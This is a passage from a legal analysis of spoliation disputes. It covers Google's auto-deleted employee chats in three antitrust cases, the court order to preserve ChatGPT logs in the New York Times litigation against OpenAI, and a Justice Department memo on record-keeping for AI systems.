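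WP Engine moved for sanctions in July. It says the sworn statements contradict the earlier assurances, though the public version of its motion blacks out most of what they contained. It asked for mandatory inferences about Mullenweg's intentions and his knowledge that his statements were false, and for limits on his testimony. It also asked the judge to use the court's inherent authority to dismiss seven counterclaims because of the alleged misstatements, not the loss itself.

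Automattic asked the court to reject the motion, and in October 2026 the judge said he was leaning towards doing so. *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reports that he called the Signal post "admittedly problematic" but did not see enough to find that evidence had been destroyed. This provisional view follows the structure of Rule 37(e), under which a court has no reason to ask about intent until it finds that evidence was lost.

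The post shows that Mullenweg was willing to receive messages that would vanish, but not that anyone accepted the invitation or wrote anything relevant to the lawsuit. It also has an innocent explanation, since an employee who passes on inside information may need protection from their employer. The magistrate judge had noted that the people contacting Mullenweg might have turned on auto-deletion themselves, since any participant in a Signal chat can do so.

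The WWE shareholders could prove much more, partly by luck. Federal agents had seized McMahon's phone and tablet in July 2023 and returned them in September 2025. The messages were gone, but a forensic examination still showed when each chat began, who took part and whether anyone had changed the deletion setting. Without such records, completely erasing a conversation may also remove the proof that it took place.

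## Google's auto-deleted chats in three antitrust cases

Google's internal chat service erased one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee changed a setting. The company left this auto-deletion on until February 2023, even for employees under litigation holds, and the plaintiffs in three antitrust cases asked for sanctions. The cases concerned Google's app store, its search engine, and its "ad tech", the software that websites and advertisers use to buy and sell advertising space. Google was found liable in all three, but only the app store case ended in a sanction for the lost chats.

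| | App store | Search | Ad tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main opponent | Epic Games | Justice Department | Justice Department |
| Lawsuit filed | 13 August 2020 | 20 October 2020 | 24 January 2023 |
| Who decided liability | A jury | Judge Mehta | Judge Brinkema |
| Decision on liability | December 2023 | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Response to the lost chats | Legal fees and a permissive adverse inference | Criticism, no sanction | Criticism, no sanction |

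### A hold that left chats to each employee

Google kept chat messages for 30 days to 18 months if a chat's "history" setting was on, and erased them after 24 hours if it was off. "Off" was the default for all one-to-one chats and many group chats. An employee could turn history on, but this saved only the messages that followed, so someone who realised at the end of a conversation that it mattered had a day to copy the earlier messages elsewhere.

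In the app store case, the hold covered about 360 people. Google's systems preserved their email automatically. For chats, Google told them to turn history on if a conversation reached a subject covered by the hold, but it left each person to decide when that had happened, and nobody audited their choices. Judge James Donato, of the federal court in San Francisco, set out these facts in a ruling on 28 March 2023, after hearing witnesses that January.

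Some of those witnesses had saved none of their chats. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), filed in the search case, former vice president Jamie Rosenberg testified that he had kept his chat history off throughout his time at Google. Jim Kolotouros, who ran partnerships for Google's Android phone software, had done the same. Testimony and chats from another employee, Tian Lim, had already led the plaintiffs to question Google's practice in a December 2021 court filing.

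Google could easily have avoided relying on these people. Genaro Lopez, who led its information governance, testified that the company could turn history on by default for every employee under a hold. Donato then ordered Google to provide more information about its practice. Google admitted that it had not turned history on by default for all the relevant people in any lawsuit in the previous five years.

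In October 2020, two months after Epic sued, Google assured Donato that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve relevant evidence. It did not tell him that most one-to-one chats were being deleted every day, so the court learned of the problem much later than it might have.

### Why Donato found intent

Google defended the 24-hour setting as a protection for employees' privacy, pointed to the cost of keeping every chat, and described chat as mostly social. It also argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule "does not call for perfection" (quoted in Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*). Google added that the plaintiffs had not explained what the chats would add to its contracts, emails and strategy documents.

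Google was already keeping the emails of people under a litigation hold, so privacy was a poor reason to erase their chats, though it is a good reason to erase casual messages in ordinary times. Cost was also a weak argument, because Donato found that Google had never assessed what preserving the chats would cost. On 7 February 2023 Google finally agreed to stop the deletion, and it did so in about two days.

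Most chat messages may well have been social, as claimed, but lawyers need the ones about sensitive business, and Google had reason to know that employees sent those too. A company document from July 2019 said that users often turned history off "to discuss sensitive topics". Another, from that September, said that people did not want their chats to be discoverable. Both documents concerned the design of the chat product, so they may have been describing Google's customers as well as its staff.

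Messages between employees are less ambiguous. In February 2021 Sameer Samat, an executive, reminded colleagues in a chat that its history was "not off". *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) describes a chat in which the head of strategy for Android's platforms wrote that she had been discussing revenue-sharing agreements "all day" with history off. She knew she was under several legal holds, and those agreements were central to the search case. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also tried to turn history off for a business conversation with other executives.

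The Department also emphasized a training exercise in which employees had to imagine a tired colleague who wanted to send the team leader an angry email at eleven at night, after a component for a product called the "gStroller" had crashed for the fourteenth time. One possible answer was to chat "off the record" instead. The rating on the slide for this answer was "Better than sending the email, but not without risk", because the other person could copy the chat and save it.

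The Department presented the slide as training in the benefits of vanishing chats. It left out that the slide marked this answer as discouraged, which Donato recorded. The exercise also concerns an outburst the writer would regret by morning and has nothing to do with a lawsuit. It shows that Google taught employees to think about which messages would last, but the messages written by people who knew they were under a hold are much stronger evidence of a plan to keep material from a litigant.

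Donato concluded that Google had lost the chats "with the intent to prevent its use in litigation", as quoted in Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. Better support for this finding comes from what Google did once it had a duty to preserve evidence than from the 24-hour default. Google knew how to stop the deletion, but it protected only email and kept quiet about leaving chat out. It had also written instructions for employees about this setting, so it is very unlikely to have forgotten it. The default alone would not have justified the finding, since Google had offered its employees off-the-record chat for years before Epic sued.

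In February 2023 Donato also ordered Google to search the chats it still had, including deleted ones that remained temporarily in backup files. Google eventually produced 52,271 chats. These revealed much about employees' habits, but they were a poor sample of the chats that were lost, because careful employees avoided saying sensitive things with history on.

### What the jury heard

In the March ruling, Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for their motion. He put off deciding on any remedy at trial until the end of discovery, when the plaintiffs would know better what might be missing.

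He made that decision in the *Pretrial Order for Epic and Match Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 20 October 2023). Having found that Google intentionally failed to preserve chats and that this harmed the plaintiffs, he chose a permissive adverse inference instruction, to be given at the end of the case. Epic could not mention the instruction in its opening statement, but it could discuss the missing chats from the first day and ask Google's witnesses what they had done to save theirs.

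The order also allowed the instruction to name up to eight subjects on which chats might be missing, depending on the evidence at trial. The subjects included Google's contracts with phone makers, its dealings with Samsung, its relationship with Apple, and Project Hug, under which Google gave leading game developers cash and other benefits if they did not launch on rival Android app stores.

On 1 December 2023, as the evidence closed, Donato told the lawyers he feared a "frontal assault on the administration of justice", according to *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends* (Albarazi, 2023). He was referring to Google's chats and to what he considered its bogus claims of attorney-client privilege, the protection for confidential communications with lawyers.

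The judge's instruction to the jury was much calmer in tone. It takes up two sentences of the court's *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023), a document of more than fifty pages. He told jurors that they had "seen evidence" that chats were deleted to prevent their use in litigation, and that they could infer that the deleted chats contained evidence unfavourable to Google.

Donato had already found intent himself, but he did not tell the jurors to accept his finding. His instruction also named none of the eight subjects, so it did not connect the missing chats to any particular deal. Jurors could therefore apply the inference to any disputed question, including whether Google's app store competed with Apple's.

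On 11 December the jury unanimously found for Epic. It decided that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for distributing Android apps and for handling payments inside them. It also found that Google had made agreements that unreasonably restrained trade, and had unlawfully tied its app store to its billing system.

Nobody can tell how much the inference contributed, because juries do not give reasons. Epic sued Apple on the same day over similar complaints, and a judge sitting without a jury rejected all of Epic's federal antitrust claims. The inference may not explain the different outcomes, because the evidence also differed. Apple allowed no rival app stores on its phones, so it had no need to pay phone makers or game developers to avoid them. Google had made such deals, and Epic could prove them with contracts and internal documents.

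Those documents were strong evidence. Samsung's representatives, for example, understood that one Google proposal was meant to "[p]revent unnecessary competition" between the companies' app stores. The jury saw more than 300 exhibits and heard from 45 witnesses over 15 days. Epic had plenty of proof without the inference, though it may have swayed a juror who was unsure about one question.

Google asked Donato to overturn the verdict. He refused in the *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law* (2024), writing that the trial had produced "even more troubling evidence" than the earlier hearing. Witnesses had described a widespread understanding inside Google that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that left no lasting record. In October 2024 he issued a three-year injunction that, among other things, required Google to let rival app stores reach users through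 its own.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict and the whole injunction on 31 July 2025. Its opinion, which appears in Google's *Appendix* (2025) to a Supreme Court petition, discusses two disputes over jury instructions but does not mention the deleted chats. It therefore neither endorses nor questions Donato's finding of intent, and a later court cannot cite it as approval of the inference.

### When Google should have stopped deleting

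The Justice Department argued that Google's duty to preserve chats for the search case began in May 2019. In the app store case, Donato used August 2020 as the start of the duty. Google was therefore deleting chats in breach of its duty for about three years and nine months by the department's date, or about two and a half years by Donato's.

The dates differ because each dispute creates its own duty to preserve evidence. From May 2019 Google had claimed legal protection for documents it withheld, describing them as material compiled for an "ongoing DOJ investigation". The Department treated this as an admission that Google foresaw a lawsuit. As a fallback, the Department pointed to 30 August 2019, when it sent Google its first civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for evidence. The later date is easier to defend because one of the withheld documents, an email from June 2019, was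 a request for legal advice about a "potential" investigation, which suggests that some people at Google were still unsure what to expect.

Epic gave Google much less warning. It hid code in its game Fortnite that let players avoid Google's payment system, then switched it on. Google removed the game from its store, and Epic sued the same day. Epic had planned the confrontation, so its duty to preserve evidence probably began well before Google's.

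The start date also limits what the plaintiffs could complain about. Google launched Project Hug because it feared that other developers would copy Epic, which had decided in 2018 to release Fortnite outside Google's store. Many of the frankest chats about the project were probably written before August 2020, and if so, Donato's sanction could not properly cover their deletion.

The Department's motion has a similar weakness. One of its examples is a chat with history off between senior executives about how Google's Chrome browser had affected the number of searches. An email about this chat dates from April 2019, a month before even the Department's preferred start date for the duty to preserve evidence. The example therefore shows that executives used auto-deleted chats for serious business, but not that Google breached the duty.

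Google could have saved much more than the duty required. At least nine people were custodians in both the search and app store cases, including Pichai and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat. If Google had turned on chat history for those nine in 2019 because of the search investigation, it would also have saved their chats about the app store.

The Department filed the ad tech lawsuit on 24 January 2023, and Google began preserving the chats of everyone under a hold about two weeks later. If its duty to preserve them had started only on the day of filing, nearly all the deletion would have been lawful for the purposes of that case.

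### What the Justice Department knew

In the search case, Google and the Department also argued about who was to blame for the problem's late discovery. In October 2019 the Department had sent Google a questionnaire about how it was preserving electronic records. Google replied on 20 November that it had a legal hold in place and that the hold "suspends auto-deletion", which was false for chats with history off.

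A year later, within weeks of being sued, Google wrote its first separate policy on keeping chats, which confirmed the 24-hour deletion. Google did not give the Department this policy until January 2023, although it had promised to update its answers to the questionnaire. By then the Department had sent two letters asking about chats, in November and December 2022, and Google had not replied to either.

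Google answered that the Department should have noticed sooner and had waited too long to ask for sanctions. It pointed to its public help pages for the chat product and to letters telling investigators in Texas that it kept "on-the-record" chats for people under a hold. It also produced correspondence from another federal investigation in which the Department's side had observed that Google was not collecting chats unless they were marked "on the record".

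The Department replied that Google had not revealed the whole practice in any of these disclosures. Google had not explained, for example, that history was off by default, or that turning it on partway through a conversation did not save the earlier messages. The Department added that Google had treated the investigations as separate when that suited it, and had refused to let the Department carry documents over from one to another.

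Google's argument deserves some weight on intent, because a company determined to hide its practice would probably not have described parts of it to several investigators. But it is a poor defence to the charge that Google failed to take reasonable steps. The Department's lawyers were entitled to rely on a direct answer to a direct question, and Google could have corrected that answer at any time.

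### Two judges who did not need an inference

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the search case on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He dealt with the chats in three pages at the end of a 286-page opinion (PYMNTS, 2024). He wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", and that the failure to preserve chats might warrant sanctions. But he imposed none, because the sanctions the plaintiffs wanted would not have changed his view of Google's liability.

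He also wrote that a company that makes its employees responsible for identifying and saving evidence does so at its own peril, and warned that Google might be less lucky in its next case.

Judge Leonie Brinkema reached the same result in the ad tech case in April 2025, after the Department had asked her for an adverse inference. According to California Insider's *Google Violated Antitrust Law With Ad Tech Business, Court Rules*, she wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on spoliation and its misuse of attorney-client privilege "may well be sanctionable". She added that she did not need to impose a sanction at that stage because she had found Google liable on the evidence she had.

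California Insider made Brinkema's remarks sound harsher than they were by telling readers that Google could face sanctions, while Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* made them sound milder by calling the destruction of evidence "alleged". Brinkema plainly thought that Google had broken the rules. But when she said its conduct "may well be sanctionable", she did not find that Google intended to deprive the government of evidence, which the severe sanctions require. Of the three judges, only Donato made that finding.

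Mehta and Brinkema could leave the question open because they were deciding the facts themselves. An adverse inference fills a gap in the proof, and a judge can wait until the end of the case to see whether a gap exists, but a jury has to receive its instructions before it deliberates. Donato could not know in October 2023, or even in December, whether Epic would win without the inference, so he had to decide whether to instruct the jury on it.

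Google might have avoided the instruction if Epic's claims had been tried without a jury. It asked for this on 31 October 2023, eleven days after Donato chose the sanction, but it had first raised the idea on 12 October, before the order, because the plaintiffs seeking damages were settling. Donato refused, and the Ninth Circuit later agreed that he was entitled to. A trial without a jury might not have helped Google much anyway, because Donato would have decided the case himself.

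The restraint of the other two judges makes more sense if sanctions are meant to repair harm than if they are meant to deter. A plaintiff who wins on the surviving evidence has lost little through the deletion, but under this approach the losing company faces no extra penalty for deleting its chats. The possibility of an adverse inference matters only in a close case, which is also where the company gains most from the evidence being missing.

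The government did not win every claim. Brinkema rejected its claim about ad networks for advertisers, for example, because it had not proved that these networks formed a separate market. Employees' chats about which companies they saw as competitors could have been relevant to that claim. The statement that the government proved its case without the chats is therefore accurate only for the claims it won.

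### The request in New York

A group of advertisers and publishers is also suing Google over ad tech in a federal court in New York. On 30 May 2025 they asked for permission to seek an adverse inference. Edelman summarises their letter in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. The plaintiffs accused Google of encouraging employees under a hold to use chats that deleted themselves, failing to make sure employees obeyed the hold, and labelling sensitive material as privileged to keep it out of discovery.

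The plaintiffs also quoted all three judges and argued that Mehta and Brinkema had declined to draw an adverse inference only because it was unnecessary. Google opposed the request within two weeks. *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats* (Sawicki, 2025) reports that Google said the plaintiffs had not shown that it hid evidence among the "mountains" of electronic information it had given them. Edelman's account of the dispute does not mention a ruling.

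Google had made much the same argument to Donato without success. If a jury hears the case, the New York judge will have to decide whether an inference is necessary before the jury decides liability.

### What the deletion cost Google

The direct penalties were small for a company of Google's size. Google paid the plaintiffs' fees for one motion. In the Epic trial, the judge told the jury that it could draw an inference against Google but did not have to. Epic was not seeking damages, so that inference could not increase the amount Google owed.

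Deleting the chats may have cost Google much more indirectly, by pushing it to settle. Between April and November 2023, after Donato's finding of intent, every plaintiff in the app store litigation except Epic settled. The states received $700 million along with changes to Google's conduct. Match Group, which owns dating apps, settled within eleven days of the order providing for the jury instruction. Google must have considered how jurors would react to weeks of questions about deleted chats. But large companies often settle shortly before a trial, and the public rulings don't show how much the chats mattered compared with the plaintiffs' other evidence.

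Google also lost credibility with Judge Donato, who would design the remedy. He was openly impatient with Google's arguments in his written orders, and he referred to the chats again when he upheld the verdict. But the Ninth Circuit found that the trial evidence about Google's contracts and market dominance amply supported the injunction, so it would be hard to argue that Google received a harsher injunction because of the deletion.

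Google bore these costs, but it also gained years in which executives could speak freely without leaving evidence. The value of this is impossible to measure because nobody outside the conversations knows what was said. Some of the chats might have helped Google, for example by showing that a disputed contract had an innocent purpose. But employees who turned history off "so that we can speak (more) freely", as one of them put it, presumably did not expect their messages to help the company in court.

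Google's three defeats do not prove that the deletion was pointless, because antitrust cases like these depend heavily on contracts, market shares and prices, which a company cannot easily keep out of its records. Mehta observed that monopolisation liability does not require a "smoking gun". The same deletion could have decided a dispute about what particular people knew or why they did something.

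By the middle of 2023, Google had good reason to doubt that auto-deleting chats was worth continuing, but it had already changed the practice. On 8 February 2023, when the Department had spent months asking about the chats and was about to file its motion, Google committed to setting history permanently to "on" for employees under a litigation hold. It has since preserved all of those employees' chats without relying on them to change a setting. The commitment does not cover employees who are not under a hold, and it did not recover chats that had already been erased.

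## The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The disputed records in the copyright litigation against OpenAI are conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public, most of whom have no connection to the case, whereas the chats in the Google cases were messages among Google employees. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles to build AI models. Other news organisations, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, brought similar suits. OpenAI's defence is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. Judge Sidney Stein presides over the combined cases in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles disputes over evidence.

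The publishers want ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of its conversations with users. The logs would support the claim that ChatGPT takes readers away from newspapers if it often gave people the text of news articles, and would help OpenAI if it hardly ever did. But OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. It also erased "temporary" chats, which users choose in advance not to save, within 30 days.

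### From refusal to order

The publishers raised these deletions with the court in January 2025 and asked for "wholesale preservation" of the logs. Wang refused, but at a conference on 22 January she asked whether OpenAI could separate the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. She pressed its lawyers on "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". The lawyers resisted what they called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

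By May, Wang had changed her mind. In *Order*, Wang (2025) explained that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside without a court order. She had also come to doubt that the deletions were minor. The January discussion had focused on the "many, many billions" of conversations that OpenAI kept, and the company had described the deleted ones only as a "fraction" of the chats on its Free, Plus and Pro plans. A new letter from the publishers suggested that the number of deleted chats was significant.

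On 13 May 2025 she therefore issued a preservation order, which is a court's direct command to keep specified records. From then on, OpenAI had to keep all output log data it would otherwise delete and store it separately, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI had the ordinary duty to preserve relevant evidence since the Times sued, if not earlier. Under that duty, the company could initially decide which logs were relevant and how much effort to put into preserving them, but the order took that decision away. OpenAI might have obtained a narrower order if it had answered Wang's January question with a proposal of its own.

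OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined on 16 May but left it free to ask again once the court had more information. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. She also refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to oppose the order, which the user called a mass surveillance programme. OpenAI then appealed to Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June.

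### What OpenAI had to keep

OpenAI told its users in June 2025 that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, except where a customer had a zero data retention agreement. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities.

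OpenAI said it would store the saved data separately in a secure system. It said only a small, audited team of its legal and security staff could access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. Preserving the data did not by itself give the publishers access to it.

OpenAI described the burden as months of engineering work at substantial expense. Most of that probably came from changing the deletion software rather than from storage. If a text conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, which is a guess, a billion would take up 10 terabytes and fit on a few hard drives, although images and uploaded files would add a lot. The software changes could more plausibly be a large job, because a company that has built its systems to erase data reliably, in many places and on a legal deadline, can't necessarily stop erasing some records without affecting the rest.

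The order came more than sixteen months after the Times sued, and it could not restore the chats that OpenAI had erased in that time.

### Privacy law and the deleted chats

OpenAI's privacy objection is serious. People discuss illnesses, divorces and legal trouble with ChatGPT, and some did so because they could delete the conversation afterwards. The order broke that expectation for a vast number of people who were not parties to the case and mostly did not know about it. Even if the publishers never saw the data, keeping it created a risk that hackers would steal it or that other litigants or investigators would demand it.

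The legal objection is weaker, though it has some force. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, except where the data is necessary for legal claims. Whether this exception covers saving millions of strangers' chats for an American lawsuit is debatable. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against producing evidence does not take away an American judge's power to order a party to produce it. OpenAI could therefore have faced an American order to keep a chat and a European claim that it had to erase the same chat.

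OpenAI also argued that the publishers could study the tens of billions of conversations it was already keeping, and that the relatively few deleted ones would add nothing new.

Wang objected in her ruling of 16 May, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), that this argument assumed "no material difference" between the chats OpenAI deleted and the chats it retained. Someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall has a reason to delete the conversation that someone asking for a recipe doesn't have. Stein accepted this reasoning in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing copyright.

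An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Users delete 100,000 of a million chats. One in 1,000 of the kept chats reproduces a news article, which makes 900, and one in 100 of the deleted chats does, which makes 1,000. An expert who studied only the kept chats would estimate that about 1,000 of the million reproduced an article, when the real number was 1,900. A larger sample of kept chats would not correct the error, because the deleted chats reproduced articles at a higher rate. If users had deleted only 10,000 chats, the estimate would be only about 8 per cent too low.

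The publishers' argument depends on how many chats users deleted and how those chats differed from the rest. In 2025, any claim about the difference was a guess. People also delete chats because they are embarrassing or confidential, and such chats may contain fewer news articles than average. If so, the deletions made OpenAI look worse than it should. The only way to find out was to keep some of the deleted chats and compare them with the rest.

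The best criticism of Wang's order to save everything is that a random sample of the chats marked for deletion, with names removed, would have been enough for that purpose. But OpenAI had not offered her such a sample when she ruled, and she could narrow the order later, whereas nobody could recover erased chats. The order was reasonable as a stopgap but is harder to justify for the four and a half months it lasted.

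### How the duty ended

On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's obligation to save newly deleted chats. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion practices for most users, but it still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. A chat that a user deleted in July 2025 could therefore remain in storage long after one deleted in October was gone.

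According to Maatman and colleagues, the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to comply with privacy law. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts, identified by domain in an appendix. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) describes these as accounts that the Times had flagged.

Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting potentially relevant data. The May order supports this conclusion. But the parties eventually agreed to exempt European users, so no judge had to decide whether American discovery or European privacy law should prevail. A company in the same position would be wise to propose such an exemption at the start.

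### Twenty million conversations

Preserving evidence is different from producing it, which means handing it to the other side. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations out of tens of billions, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI drew the sample from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024.

A sample of 20 million chats is large enough for most statistical purposes. If one chat in 1,000 reproduced an article, the sample would contain about 20,000 such chats, give or take roughly 300 by chance. Once the parties had settled on a sample, their dispute shifted from the whole archive to whether the publishers should see all 20 million conversations or only the relevant ones.

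OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. It said more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The publishers asked the court for the full sample on 15 October 2025, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it with identifying details removed.

In a letter a week later, OpenAI (2025) complained that her earlier rulings concerned preservation and did not settle this question. The two sides also disagreed about a precedent, a case music publishers had brought against the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had offered to produce 5 million prompt-output pairs without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI pointed out that the judge there never had to decide whether a company could be forced to do so.

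OpenAI was right about the limits of that precedent, but the publishers had a practical reason for wanting the full sample. A search for "New York Times" will miss a reply that repeats a Times article without naming the paper. If OpenAI chose the search terms, the publishers could not tell how many such replies the search had missed. With the full sample, they could run their own comparisons.

OpenAI took its objection to Stein on 24 November (OpenAI, 2025), and on 5 January 2026 he upheld the order to produce the sample. *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* (Particle.news) reports that he thought the safeguards adequately protected users' privacy. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats, and describes the sample as one per cent of OpenAI's data. But if OpenAI was keeping tens of billions of conversations, the 20 million in the sample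 are at most 0.2 per cent.

The sample that the publishers won did not include the chats that OpenAI saved under the preservation order, because the sample ended in November 2024 and the order began in May 2025. Wang and Stein had justified the order by the possibility that deleted chats were different from those users kept, but the sample cannot be used to test that. The saved chats could still be compared with the sample, although people may have used ChatGPT differently in the summer of 2025 than they did earlier.

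### The motion for sanctions

By January 2026 the publishers were also accusing OpenAI of spoliation. According to Particle.news, they alleged that OpenAI had deleted or substituted millions of the logs selected for the sample and had continued its routine destruction despite the court's directives. Ars Technica reports that they wanted to know whether OpenAI could retrieve logs lost in "mass deletions" and asked the court to make OpenAI explain the extent of the destruction across all its products.

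A random sample is reliable because every chat had the same chance of selection. If chats that users deleted were replaced with others, the sample would still contain 20 million chats, but it would again leave out the kind of conversation that worried Wang.

The publishers also complained that, in the surviving logs, OpenAI had converted the conversations' identifiers into scrambled codes and made billions of redactions, some of which hid the names of newspapers and reporters. If these redactions were all in the 20 million chats, there were at least a hundred per chat on average. A log with the newspaper's name blacked out is much less useful in this case, but if OpenAI still has the original, the log is not lost and a judge can order a better copy.

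On 9 July 2026 the publishers filed a broader motion for sanctions. In their brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. They also allege that OpenAI already had searchable logs with identifying details removed, and that by mischaracterising these logs it forced the publishers and the court to accept the sample of 20 million.

The publishers say they learned this from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given five written declarations and testified on the company's behalf. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes their account of his testimony. They say the court ordered a second deposition because Monaco had come unprepared to the first and OpenAI had obstructed it. In the second, they say, he revealed that the company could run the searches.

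Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers also accuse OpenAI in their motion of deleting ChatGPT logs. Steven Lieberman, who represents the Daily News and seven sister papers, said they asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence". Among other sanctions, the publishers want OpenAI to pay their legal fees for obtaining evidence that they say it improperly withheld. These fees could be large, as AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the Times's spending on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity, at more than $28 million.

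OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people as its case weakened. The company responded in court on 14 August. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and based their motion on routine practices in a heavily litigated case.

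The two main accusations call for different legal treatment. Rule 37(e) covers only lost information, so it does not apply to training data and logs that OpenAI still has, even if the company lied about whether it could search them. The court would have to use its other powers over false statements and withheld evidence. Lying and withholding may also be easier to prove, because the publishers can compare Monaco's testimony with what OpenAI had said before.

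Rule 37(e) covers deleted logs, and the date of each deletion matters a great deal. For chats erased between January and May 2025, OpenAI can point out that Wang had refused the publishers' request to stop the deletion. This is a good argument that the company was acting reasonably, although her refusal to order it to save everything was not permission to delete logs it knew were relevant. After 13 May, erasing chats that the order covered would have violated the order itself, which a judge can punish separately.

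The severe sanctions for lost logs would still require proof that OpenAI meant to deprive the publishers of them. A program that erases chats when users ask has an obvious innocent purpose, and it would have erased the same chats if nobody had sued. The allegation about the sample is potentially more damaging, since OpenAI knew that those chats were going to be evidence. But the cause may have been an automatic process that kept carrying out users' deletion requests after the chats had been selected. The court would need OpenAI's internal records to determine whether OpenAI was careless or decided to let the deletions continue.

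The motion was apparently still undecided in early December 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the parties were waiting for Stein to rule on summary judgment, which could decide the fair use question without a trial. When OpenAI updated its web page about the lawsuit around the end of October, it added a successful motion to strike and two orders that narrowed the claims. It would probably have added a ruling against sanctions if there had been one.

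### Zero data retention and the Justice Department

Wang's order could stop OpenAI from deleting logs, but it did not require the company to create logs where it had agreed to keep none. Many businesses have good reasons to want zero data retention. A hospital or law firm, for example, may be unwilling to leave confidential material on another company's computers. But with zero data retention, the provider usually has nothing for a later litigation hold to preserve.

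The Justice Department's memorandum of 3 December 2026 deals with this choice directly. It applies to companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026), the name federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September. Robinson observes that the definition is broad enough to cover many ordinary business tools.

Attorney General Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what an AI system did and what people did with it, including the instructions they gave and the warnings they received. One suggested test is whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers.

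Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier contract, emails the other company and books the order overnight. The email and the order would normally survive in the business's own files. But the instructions that led the agent to change the price might be lost if the model's provider kept nothing and the business did not log them itself. Prosecutors judging whether zero data retention was reasonable should also ask whether the company kept other evidence. A business needs its own log if it lets an agent spend money, but it has little to explain if it chooses zero data retention for a tool that corrects spelling.

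The memorandum creates no new duty, and according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), it does not require any particular "recordkeeping procedure". Poor record-keeping also does not prove a crime because, as Robinson explains, a finding that a company's controls are deficient does not by itself establish the state of mind that most offences require.

Unlike a judge applying Rule 37(e), a prosecutor assessing a compliance programme can look at choices a company made before any duty to preserve began, and ask why it arranged to keep no record. But a company that expects prosecutors never to investigate it can ignore the advice.

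Robinson suggests watching how retention choices made to comply with privacy law are treated. A company can reduce the conflict between privacy and preservation by asking its provider to store nothing and keeping its own restricted log, with a fixed date for erasing it. The conflict remains, because the log may contain the same personal data the company was trying to protect, and someone must still decide how long to keep it.

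## When a duty to preserve would begin under an AI inspection agreement

As of December 2026, no agreement in force appears to give foreign inspectors a right to enter an AI developer's premises, so no developer has to keep records for them. Researchers still write about such agreements as a future possibility. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that methods for checking exported chips could later help monitor "future international AI agreements". In their proposal, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier AI.

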